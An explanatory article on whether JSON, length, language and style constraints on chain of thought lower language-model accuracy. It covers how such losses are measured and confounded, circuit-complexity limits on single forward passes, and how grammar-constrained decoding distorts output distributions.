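# Do style and format constraints on chain of thought degrade reasoning accuracy?

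## What is being constrained, and how a loss of accuracy is measured

Style and format constraints on chain of thought are rules about how a language model writes out its reasoning. A developer may want the steps in JSON (a text format of named fields that other software can read), in under 80 words, in French, or without commas. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early and much-disputed paper on the subject, argues that JSON is useful because free-form answers vary so much between models that developers have to write complicated code to extract the final answer. It is less clear whether such rules make a model worse at solving problems. Studies of JSON alone have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

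### Tokens, steps and traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each token the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

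Chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. If three pens cost 4 dollars each and a coupon takes off 2 dollars, the chain of thought might be "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10", and the answer "10". Many models write such steps as part of an ordinary reply, often because the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models do it by default because their developers have trained them to write long intermediate reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach the right answer.

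A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace sits between special markers, and the visible output is everything after it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. Its trace began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already broke the rule, but a user who saw only the visible output, "15", could not have known. Kwon and colleagues had to leave the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series out of their tests because those services did not return reasoning traces in October 2025.

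### Four kinds of rule, three ways to impose one

Format rules govern the layout of the text. A Markdown rule might require a heading "Reasoning" with the steps under it, then a heading "Answer". A schema is more specific and fixes the output's fields, their order and their types, such as a JSON object with a text field called "reasoning" followed by one called "answer". Length rules cap the number of words or tokens ("respond with less than 80 words"). Language rules set the language of the steps, such as Chinese only. Style rules govern surface features of the prose. Those in *ReasonIF* include writing everything in capitals and ending with a fixed disclaimer.

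The simplest way to impose any of these constraints is to ask for it in the prompt. The model may not follow the instruction, and it usually doesn't when the instruction is about the reasoning trace.

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero, so the model can only continue in a permitted way. This works well for JSON, whose grammar specifies exactly which characters may come next. It works much less well for "reason in French". A block list can keep out Chinese characters, but it can't separate French from English as easily because they share an alphabet and many tokens.

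The remaining option is training, which makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Kwon and colleagues collected traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, rewrote them to follow rules like the ones above, and trained the model further on the rewritten versions. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward traces that are short or that stay in one language.

### The format tax

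To find out what a rule costs, researchers need a free-form baseline: the same model on the same questions, with no constraint on how it writes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost of a format as a subtraction:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{free-form}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{required format}}$$

The loss of accuracy is a model's free-form accuracy minus its accuracy under the constraint, so a positive number means accuracy fell. If a model gets 80% of questions right in free form and 74% in JSON, the loss is 6 percentage points. The same subtraction works for rules about length, language or style.

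Everything else has to stay fixed between the two runs, including the token limit, the sampling settings and whether the model produces a reasoning trace. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that turning the trace on or off in reasoning models can change the scores and even reverse the result of a comparison.

### Is a 6-point drop real?

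Suppose those two accuracies come from 100 questions. Because both runs used the same questions, the results can go into one table:

| | Right under the constraint | Wrong under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in free form** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong in free form** | 4 | 16 |

The model lost 10 questions and gained 4. The other 86 came out the same both times and carry no information about which condition is better. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the 14 that changed. If the constraint made no difference, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin. The p-value is the chance that 14 fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction:

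$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{2 \times 1471}{16384} \approx 0.18$$

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. Fair coin flips would produce a split like this about one time in six, so a 6-point drop on 100 questions is weak evidence that the constraint reduces accuracy. The drop doesn't show that the constraint is harmless either, since a true loss of 10 points would fit the same data.

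Whether a drop in accuracy is statistically significant depends on the numbers of questions lost and gained as well as the size of the drop. Losing six of 100 questions and gaining none gives a 6-point drop, with p about 0.03. Losing 100 of 1,000 and gaining 40 gives the same drop, but p is below one in a million. Readers therefore need the counts of lost and gained questions, or the per-question results, and papers often leave them out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) complain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that most work on compressing models reports only the accuracies.

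They also show why pairing the questions matters. When two versions of a model each score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions, treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, which is enough to hide a real loss. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only look for damage. A two-sided test is safer here because a format can also help.

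*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a real case close to the made-up one. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. The model got 10 problems right only in free form and 3 right only in JSON, which gives a p-value of 0.092. Pooling these results with a set of graduate science questions lowered p to 0.024, but adding a third, much harder set raised it to 0.17. Fan labels the pooled figure exploratory, which seems right, because a result that depends on which benchmarks are pooled is little more than a reason to investigate further.

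The model itself also adds noise. Software usually picks its tokens partly at random, so two runs of the free-form baseline would give different answers to some questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found that accuracy on small benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on sets of that size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) supports this advice. It finds that this kind of noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it.

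Models behind a commercial interface can also change between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% under Fan's most elaborate JSON schema in the original experiment, but 60% and 63% in a later check. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That may be right, but scores in the check's other conditions stayed stable, so an intermittent format effect is hard to rule out.

### Four ways to mistake something else for a loss of reasoning

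Even a significant drop in measured accuracy may occur because the scoring program missed correct answers, rather than because the model reasoned worse. Lee and colleagues found this problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their rule-based scorer rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10", and "864" where the key had "864 in²". They then had a language model judge the same responses. By its verdicts, the rule-based scorer had missed a correct answer in 3.3% of free-form responses and 10.5% of Markdown ones. Correcting for these misses reduces the apparent accuracy loss from Markdown, across their ten models, from about 8 points to about 1. Over all formats, switching to the judge reduced the average loss on this benchmark from 10.1 points to 6.6.

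Sources differ on how forgiving a scorer should be. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend one that copes with parsing problems and recognises equivalent expressions. *What Broke & Why* prefers strict scoring, because a program that takes the last number in the text will sometimes give credit for a stray number. For measuring the format tax, the most important requirement is that the scorer misses right answers equally often in both conditions. For a developer whose software has to read the output, however, an unreadable right answer is still a failure. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) counts an output as a success only if it is both correct and valid JSON. By that measure, small models with plain prompting scored 0%, although they solved a substantial share of the problems. Studies should report both the share of answers that are correct and the share that are correct and in a valid format.

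Differences in prompt length can also be mistaken for an effect of format. Fan's free-form prompt was 82 characters long, while the JSON prompt was 1,774 and included instructions to restate the problem, list known values and verify each step. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt of 1,280 characters with the same instructions, but let the model answer in ordinary prose. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 88.7% with the short prompt, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The extra instructions therefore account for 8 of the 36.2 points lost between the short prompt and JSON. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by converting one template into every format. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 24 pairings of task and format, judged each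 at two significance thresholds, and found no causal effect of format in 43 of the 48 resulting scenarios.

Truncation explains most of the remaining 28.2 points in Fan's experiment, which could otherwise look like an effect of JSON itself. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses and none of its short-prompt responses. Of the 49 truncated responses, 45 were wrong. Fan reports no parse failures, but the scorer used the last number in the text when it could not read the JSON, so a truncated response could still yield a number, usually a wrong one. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, JSON accuracy rose to 84.0% and the gap to free form shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7.

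Truncation does not explain all of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lost 28 points under the same schema without ever hitting the token limit, and raising the limit barely helped. For Haiku, the remedy was a larger token limit, but a developer who had read only the headline number would probably have dropped JSON instead.

The last confound is non-compliance. A run labelled "JSON" or "under 80 words" includes every output, even those that ignored the request. Lee and colleagues found that only 55.7% of outputs from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) were in the required format when it was specified only in the prompt.

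### Requesting a rule and obeying it

The compliance rate is the share of outputs that obey the constraint. It needs its own baseline, which is the share that would obey it without being told to. Kwon and colleagues set their word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of traces produced without any instruction, so their baseline is about 20%.

With partial compliance, the format tax measures the effect of requesting the constraint, which can be far from the effect of obeying it. Suppose that 20% of outputs obey, that obeying costs 10 points of accuracy, and that the request does nothing to the outputs that ignore it. The average loss is then

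$$0.20 \times 10 + 0.80 \times 0 = 2 \text{ points.}$$

The loss would not be noticeable on 100 questions. A study could report that the rule barely lowers accuracy, and a developer who then enforced it on every output would lose 10 points of accuracy.

Dividing the 2 points by the compliance rate to work backwards is safe only if the request doesn't lower accuracy when the model ignores it. There is reason to doubt this for formats. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free form and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Adding constrained decoding raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy only to 55.7%, so most of the loss was already present when barely more than half of the outputs complied.

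Models seem to follow constraints more often on easy questions, so comparing the accuracy of outputs that follow a constraint with those that break it can misrepresent the constraint's effect. Across the five question sets in *ReasonIF*, compliance in the reasoning trace rose with accuracy for all six models, with an average correlation of 0.784.

Suppose a model gets 90% of a test's 50 easy questions right and 40% of its 50 hard ones, and following the rule has no effect on its accuracy. If the model follows the rule on 20 easy questions and 5 hard ones, it gets 20 of those 25 right, or 80%, and 45 of the other 75, or 60%. The rule appears to raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, but only because the model followed it mostly on easy questions. In the same way, a rule that lowers accuracy could appear harmless.

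The sounder comparison is between all outputs from a model asked to follow the constraint and free-form answers to the same questions, with the compliance rate reported alongside the result. Comparing only the compliant outputs with free-form answers to the same questions is better than the naive split because it holds the questions fixed, but it can still mislead. On a given question, an attempt that happens to go smoothly may be more likely both to follow the constraint and to be right.

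## Why the written steps carry part of the computation

Some constraints should lower accuracy even in a perfectly run comparison. A language model does part of its computing by writing text and reading it back, so a rule that leaves no room for that text also removes computation. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much, but their results rest on assumptions that matter when applying them to real models.

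### One pass per token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token in the text, using the lists that the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. One pass through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

Within a layer, a model can process all the tokens at the same time. It has to run the layers in order, because each uses the output of the one below. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work to a pass but no serial work, as He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

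Writing a token gets around this limit. The new token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, so a result from the top layer becomes available to the first layer. Later passes can also look up numbers that earlier passes computed, but these lookups add no depth because each layer can use only numbers from the layer below. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer has run 500 successive passes, and each could use the tokens written by earlier ones.

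Computer scientists use circuits, which are networks of simple gates, to describe the limit on what a single pass can compute. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays constant and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC0 includes a fair number of problems, such as multiplying long numbers. It seems to exclude problems that require a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, with no shortcut.

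In one forward pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, provided the numbers inside the model have limited precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results about transformers without chain of thought place them within this class.

### Five boxes and six swaps

Suppose that boxes 1 to 5 hold balls A to E. A prompt lists six swaps and asks which ball ends up in box 4. A model that can write freely might record the contents of the boxes after each swap:

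| Swap | Contents of boxes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Boxes 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Boxes 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| Boxes 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| Boxes 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| Boxes 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap, so the work per row stays the same however long the list of swaps is. The last row gives the answer, B.

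If the model may write only that one letter, it has to combine all six swaps in a single pass. The best known approach is to merge neighbours: swaps 1 and 2 become one rearrangement, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, all in parallel. A second round merges two of the three results, and a third adds the remaining one. By this method 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model's number of layers is fixed, so the method fails in any given model once the list is long enough. Nobody knows a method for five objects that needs only a fixed number of rounds and a manageable number of gates, though TC0 circuits can do this for three or four objects.

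The written record can be much shorter than the table. To find the ball in box 4, the model can work backwards and write only where that ball was before each swap: 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 2. Box 2 held B at the start, so the ball is B. This record uses six digits instead of thirty letters but still has one step per swap. A rule that forced this brevity need not reduce accuracy, whereas a limit of three digits would force the model to do several swaps at once.

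He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of this task with sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Models that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement solved the task at every length. Models that learned to answer directly did well on short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. With more layers, the drop came at longer lengths. The researchers also trained models to write a set number of steps, and only those with one step for every rearrangement solved the task.

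### How much the extra steps buy

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of length *n*, they found:

| Tokens before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* of working memory |
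| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and perhaps more |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps up to some fixed power of *n* |

The swap puzzle belongs in the third row. Five balls in five boxes have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track the arrangement through any list of swaps.

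Behind the table is a pair of bounds. If CoT(*t*) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n).$$

The left side means that *t* tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. This result assumes an idealised transformer, whose attention averages equally over the tokens it selects and whose normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. The right side, which holds without those idealisations, means that an ordinary computer with memory of about *t* + log *n* can imitate the transformer, so a short chain of thought can add only limited power.

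A logarithmic number of steps probably helps even less than the table suggests. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), it leaves the model inside TC0. This is because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of length log *n* is a fixed power of *n*. With two possible tokens and ten positions, for example, there are only 1,024 chains. A shallow circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so writing the chain adds nothing that parallel computation couldn't provide.

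Other results support this. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that *T* written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In its experiments, on tasks that included combining permutations, chain of thought helped most in models with few layers.

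These theorems mostly concern how many steps are enough. Someone setting a word limit would find it more useful to know how many are necessary, but fewer results address that. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds for a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at a single position. In that model, multiplication, finding a median and parity (deciding whether a list has an odd number of ones) need a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network without loops takes more, roughly the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. If real models behave at all similarly, a fixed limit of 80 words would do no harm on small problems and a lot on large ones, and a benchmark average would hide the difference.

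### A grammar that allows only answers

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to constrained decoding. If a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the longest output has a fixed length, so the model gets at most a fixed number of passes however long the question is. Joining a fixed number of constant-depth circuits end to end gives another constant-depth circuit, so the model can solve only problems in TC0 under such a grammar.

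Their example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the grammar allows only 0 or 1, the model must answer in a single pass. It can't get every network right that way unless TC0 equals NL, a class that seems to be much larger and in which this problem is among the hardest.

The second half of the theorem concerns a looser grammar. Banerjee and colleagues still require the answer to be in the original format, but allow any number of reasoning symbols before it. For any Turing machine that finishes within some fixed power of *n* steps, there is a transformer that can imitate it under this grammar. The transformer writes one symbol for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and what it is reading, and then gives the answer.

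The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. The negative result applies to every transformer that meets these assumptions. The positive result is weaker, because it shows only that a suitable transformer exists for each Turing machine, by constructing one. It therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a reasoning field will restore an existing model's accuracy.

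Banerjee and colleagues' experiments fit the theory fairly well. They gave nine open models word problems whose answers were algebraic expressions. On average, the models got 27.0% right when they answered directly with no grammar, 28.3% when a grammar forced a direct answer, and 31.6% when they wrote out steps with no grammar. Apart from removing the steps, blocking tokens didn't visibly reduce accuracy. The measured gain from the steps is small but probably an underestimate, since 5% to 18% of the expressions written after steps without the grammar had syntax errors. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because expressions can be arbitrarily long, so the set of permitted outputs is infinite. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to such grammars.

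In a second experiment, three models translated English arguments into formal logic, with and without a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. Average accuracy was 35.0% with the grammar and 29.2% without it. Much of that gain probably came from fewer syntax errors, but there is no sign that a grammar allowing reasoning reduced accuracy.

### The unproved part

The claim that one pass can't handle long lists of swaps depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from a class called NC1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, and the method of merging neighbours shows that the puzzle is one of them. With five objects, the puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 only if the two classes differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on the same conjecture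 and calls it widely believed, but nobody seems to have proved it as of early December 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described proving strong limits on TC0 circuits as a central open problem.

In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks as complexity theory's most important result of the year. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, so it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. A month earlier OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that researchers had used to derive many other hardness results (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The fact that a conjecture is widely believed is thus weaker support for it than it seemed a year ago.

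If the model's numbers have a fixed precision, one pass provably isn't enough, whether or not the conjecture is true. One pass then falls within AC0, which is like TC0 without the majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, and the swap puzzle contains parity as a special case. If each 1 in a list means "swap boxes 1 and 2" and each 0 means "swap boxes 3 and 4", ball A ends up in box 2 exactly when the number of ones is odd.

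### From theorems to real constraints

The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Every deployed model has a token limit, so its set of possible outputs is finite, and the CRANE theorem formally applies even when that limit is a million tokens. In practice, it is more useful to ask whether the constraint leaves enough room for the steps a given problem needs.

A JSON schema with a long free-text reasoning field usually leaves room for the intermediate steps, provided the field comes before the answer. It has the same structure as Banerjee and colleagues' looser grammar, with some quotation marks and braces added. A rule about commas or capital letters doesn't remove any steps either. But tokens that the format dictates in advance, such as required headings, are poor substitutes for reasoning because they carry no results from one pass to the next. According to a proof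 by He and colleagues, replacing a chain of thought with filler reduces the model to what a shallow circuit could achieve.

The results in *CRANE* are also about worst cases. A problem can lie outside TC0 even though a shallow circuit gets almost every instance right. He and colleagues therefore study average accuracy. They conclude that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass does no better than guessing on long random sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for ordinary mathematics questions. When He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models on competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop overstates what the models lose in computation, because a finished chain often contains the answer and these models had learned to rely on their chains.

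For some problems, however, written steps may be more necessary than the theory suggests. Parity and multiplication are in TC0, yet Amiri and colleagues note evidence that transformers need written steps for them in practice. Training may fail to find a circuit that solves a problem even when one exists.

Changing the punctuation doesn't reduce what a transformer could compute, but a model trained to reason in ordinary prose may still reason worse in another format. The open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy from the format request alone, although they could still reason inside that format. Lack of room to reason can't explain this loss, unless the request also led the models to write fewer steps.

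## Masking tokens: how constrained decoding works and what it changes

Constrained decoding makes invalid output impossible, but it can change which answer a model gives, even when the format leaves plenty of room for reasoning. At each step, the software blocks tokens that would break the format, without accounting for how likely the model is to finish in the right format after each token that remains. In the largest comparison so far, constrained decoding reduced accuracy less than asking for the format in the prompt did, with one large exception.

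### From grammar to mask

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small models with a JSON schema for booking meetings, whose "duration_minutes" field had to hold a whole number of at least 1. Suppose a model is partway through a booking and about to write that number.

A program called an incremental parser reads the output as it grows and tracks its position in the grammar. This position is the parser state. Here the state is "inside the arguments, at the start of a whole number". From it, the software works out which tokens could come next and still leave some way to finish a valid string. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero. With made-up probabilities, the step looks like this:

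| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.83 |
| " | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| 45 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.17 |
| half | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60 to make them sum to 1 again, a step called renormalisation. It then picks a token, updates the parser state and repeats until the object is complete. After masking, 30 is still five times as likely as 45. Masking would also allow 180, because the grammar requires only a whole number.

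The loop works with any method of picking tokens, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step. Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities, so they depend on the provider to run the mask. Some rules need no parser. For example, a mask that blocks Chinese characters is a fixed list of tokens.

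### Masking and the ideal distribution

Let $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ be the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after all the tokens before it. Masking picks tokens with probability

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[x_{\le i}\text{ can still become valid}]}{\sum_t p(t \mid x_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[x_{<i}\,t\text{ can still become valid}]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary.

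The ideal is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x'\text{ is valid}]}$$

A developer could get only valid outputs by letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid ones, which is called rejection sampling. Masking can give very different results.

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, the only valid continuation has probability 0.01. After B, the only valid continuation has probability 0.9. Writing freely, the model produces the valid A string with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the valid B string with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The A string's share of the ideal distribution is therefore

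$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.09} \approx 9\%.$$

Masking allows both first tokens because each can lead to a valid string, so the decoder picks A 90% of the time. It must then take the one valid continuation, however unlikely that is, so the A string comes out 90% of the time instead of 9%.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified the quantity that masking leaves out. They call it expected future grammaticality, and it is the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, will end up with a valid string. If *c* stands for this probability, the ideal way to pick the next token is

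$$p^*(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot c(x_{\le i}).$$

In the example, *c* is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, but masking treats both as 1. Masking causes no distortion if *c* is the same for every allowed token, and almost none if the model would nearly always have written valid output anyway. Describing the format in the prompt should reduce the distortion because it makes valid output more likely.

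Park and colleagues also showed the effect in a real model. They asked the open model Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

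The ideal distribution is called ideal only because it preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid strings. If the A string in the example were the right answer, masking would be more accurate than sampling from the ideal distribution.

### Getting closer to the ideal

Rejection sampling is exact but slow. In the A/B example it would need about ten attempts per valid output, and with a strict grammar and a long output it might never finish.

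Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and updates its estimates of *c* after each output. If the first sample is the A string, ASAp records that the mask blocked 99% of the probability after A and lowers its estimate there from 1 to 0.01. Its estimate for B is still 1. On the next draw, A's weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B's is 0.1, so A has a probability of about 8%. Once ASAp has sampled B, it corrects its estimate for B to 0.9, and A's probability reaches the ideal 9%.

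Real grammars have far more branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from the open model Mistral-7B, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. Effects on correctness were mixed. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times and masking was correct 363 times. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems.

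Another approach is sequential Monte Carlo, which *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed for controlling language models. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, regularly dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. With ten partial outputs in the A/B example, about nine start with A and one with B. At the next token, the method weights each output by the share of probability the mask left available, which is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The nine A outputs then have a total weight of 0.09 and the B output has a weight of 0.9, so A's share is again about 9%. But there is a 35% chance that all ten start with A, and then the method can only return A.

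In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) built a system on the 2023 framework. They attribute the system's performance gains to a better approximation of the ideal distribution.

Both approaches generate much more text than they return. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small model on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar to predict *c* from the parser state and the candidate token. The method's output distributions were four to five times closer to the ideal than those from masking, by a standard measure of difference. It took at most 25% longer than masking, while ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than masking.

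*GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this method scored 9.8 points higher on average than masking alone, with no extra computation during generation. On two of the tasks it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which used ten times as much generation. Training can improve the model's existing preferences, which even perfect sampling would only reproduce.

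Park et al. and Özgü et al. tested mostly short formal outputs, such as programs and database queries. Their results give little idea of how much improved sampling would help a model that writes several hundred words of reasoning inside a JSON field.

### Odd tokens and strict grammars

A model's tokens don't match the units of a grammar one to one. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, the operator "bvand" is a single unit in the grammar, but the model starts it with the tokens "b" and "v". Conversely, one token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a JSON field name and the colon after it. Masking software has to work out these overlaps for the whole vocabulary, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes as hard to do efficiently.

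Software that allowed only one unit per token would block a token that combines a quotation mark and a colon, so the model would have to write them separately. The text would look the same to a reader, but the token sequence would be different and possibly rare in the model's training data, which could make its next predictions worse. It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy in practice.

A grammar can also be stricter than its author intended. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used bars the characters "<" and ">" from the reasoning text, so a model can't write "x < 3" there. *Language Models Need Some Space* reports that when models write code, masks that exclude every invalid program often exclude some valid ones too, and this can make models write significantly fewer working programs.

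### The prompt's share and the mask's share

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of masking by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask, across 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. The prompt, the mask or both made a statistically significant difference in 39 combinations. The prompt lowered accuracy in 36 of these, and the mask contributed to a loss in 15, including three where only the mask had an effect. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask by another 1.6. The mask made far more outputs valid but did not improve accuracy.

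Counting significant results favours the larger effect, because tests on a few hundred questions will usually miss a loss of one or two points. The averages are more informative, but the effect of masking differs between tasks. On MATH-500, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when prompted for JSON and 11.0 when a mask also enforced it. On graduate science questions, the corresponding losses were 6.9 and 7.3. One possible reason, which Lee and colleagues didn't test, is that mathematical notation is full of backslashes, which JSON restricts. A mask would block the usual "\sqrt" and force the model to double the backslash.

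The split also depends on which step comes first. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask with a prompt that never mentions the format, because it produced incoherent output. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, did test that combination. They gave 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters questions about short passages, and the masked models had to reply with a JSON object containing a single "answer" field. Five were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other six had further training to follow instructions. Averaging the accuracies over each group gives:

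| Models | Ordinary prompt, no mask | Ordinary prompt, mask | JSON prompt, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.1% | 14.8% | 56.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | 70.7% | 56.8% | 62.4% |

Base models did very badly with the mask unless the prompt also described the format. The formulas predict this, because a base model that hasn't been prompted for JSON is unlikely to finish a valid object on its own. The mask hurt instruction-tuned models less. Most of their gain from the JSON prompt came from one model, OLMo-7B. Without it, their average fell from 73.0% with no mask to 64.6% with a mask and an ordinary prompt, and to 64.7% with a mask and a JSON prompt, so the mask accounted for the whole loss in this experiment.

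So the 1.6-point drop that Lee and colleagues found is the effect of masking a model whose prompt already asks for the format. Prompts usually do ask for it in practice, but the result doesn't show that masks are harmless in general.

Schall and de Melo conclude that constrained decoding often helps base models and often hurts instruction-tuned ones. On their passage questions, all six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy, but only two of the five base models gained, so these results support the claim about instruction-tuned models better than the one about base models. The scoring may also have favoured free text, because any answer containing the correct phrase counted as right, and longer answers are more likely to contain it.

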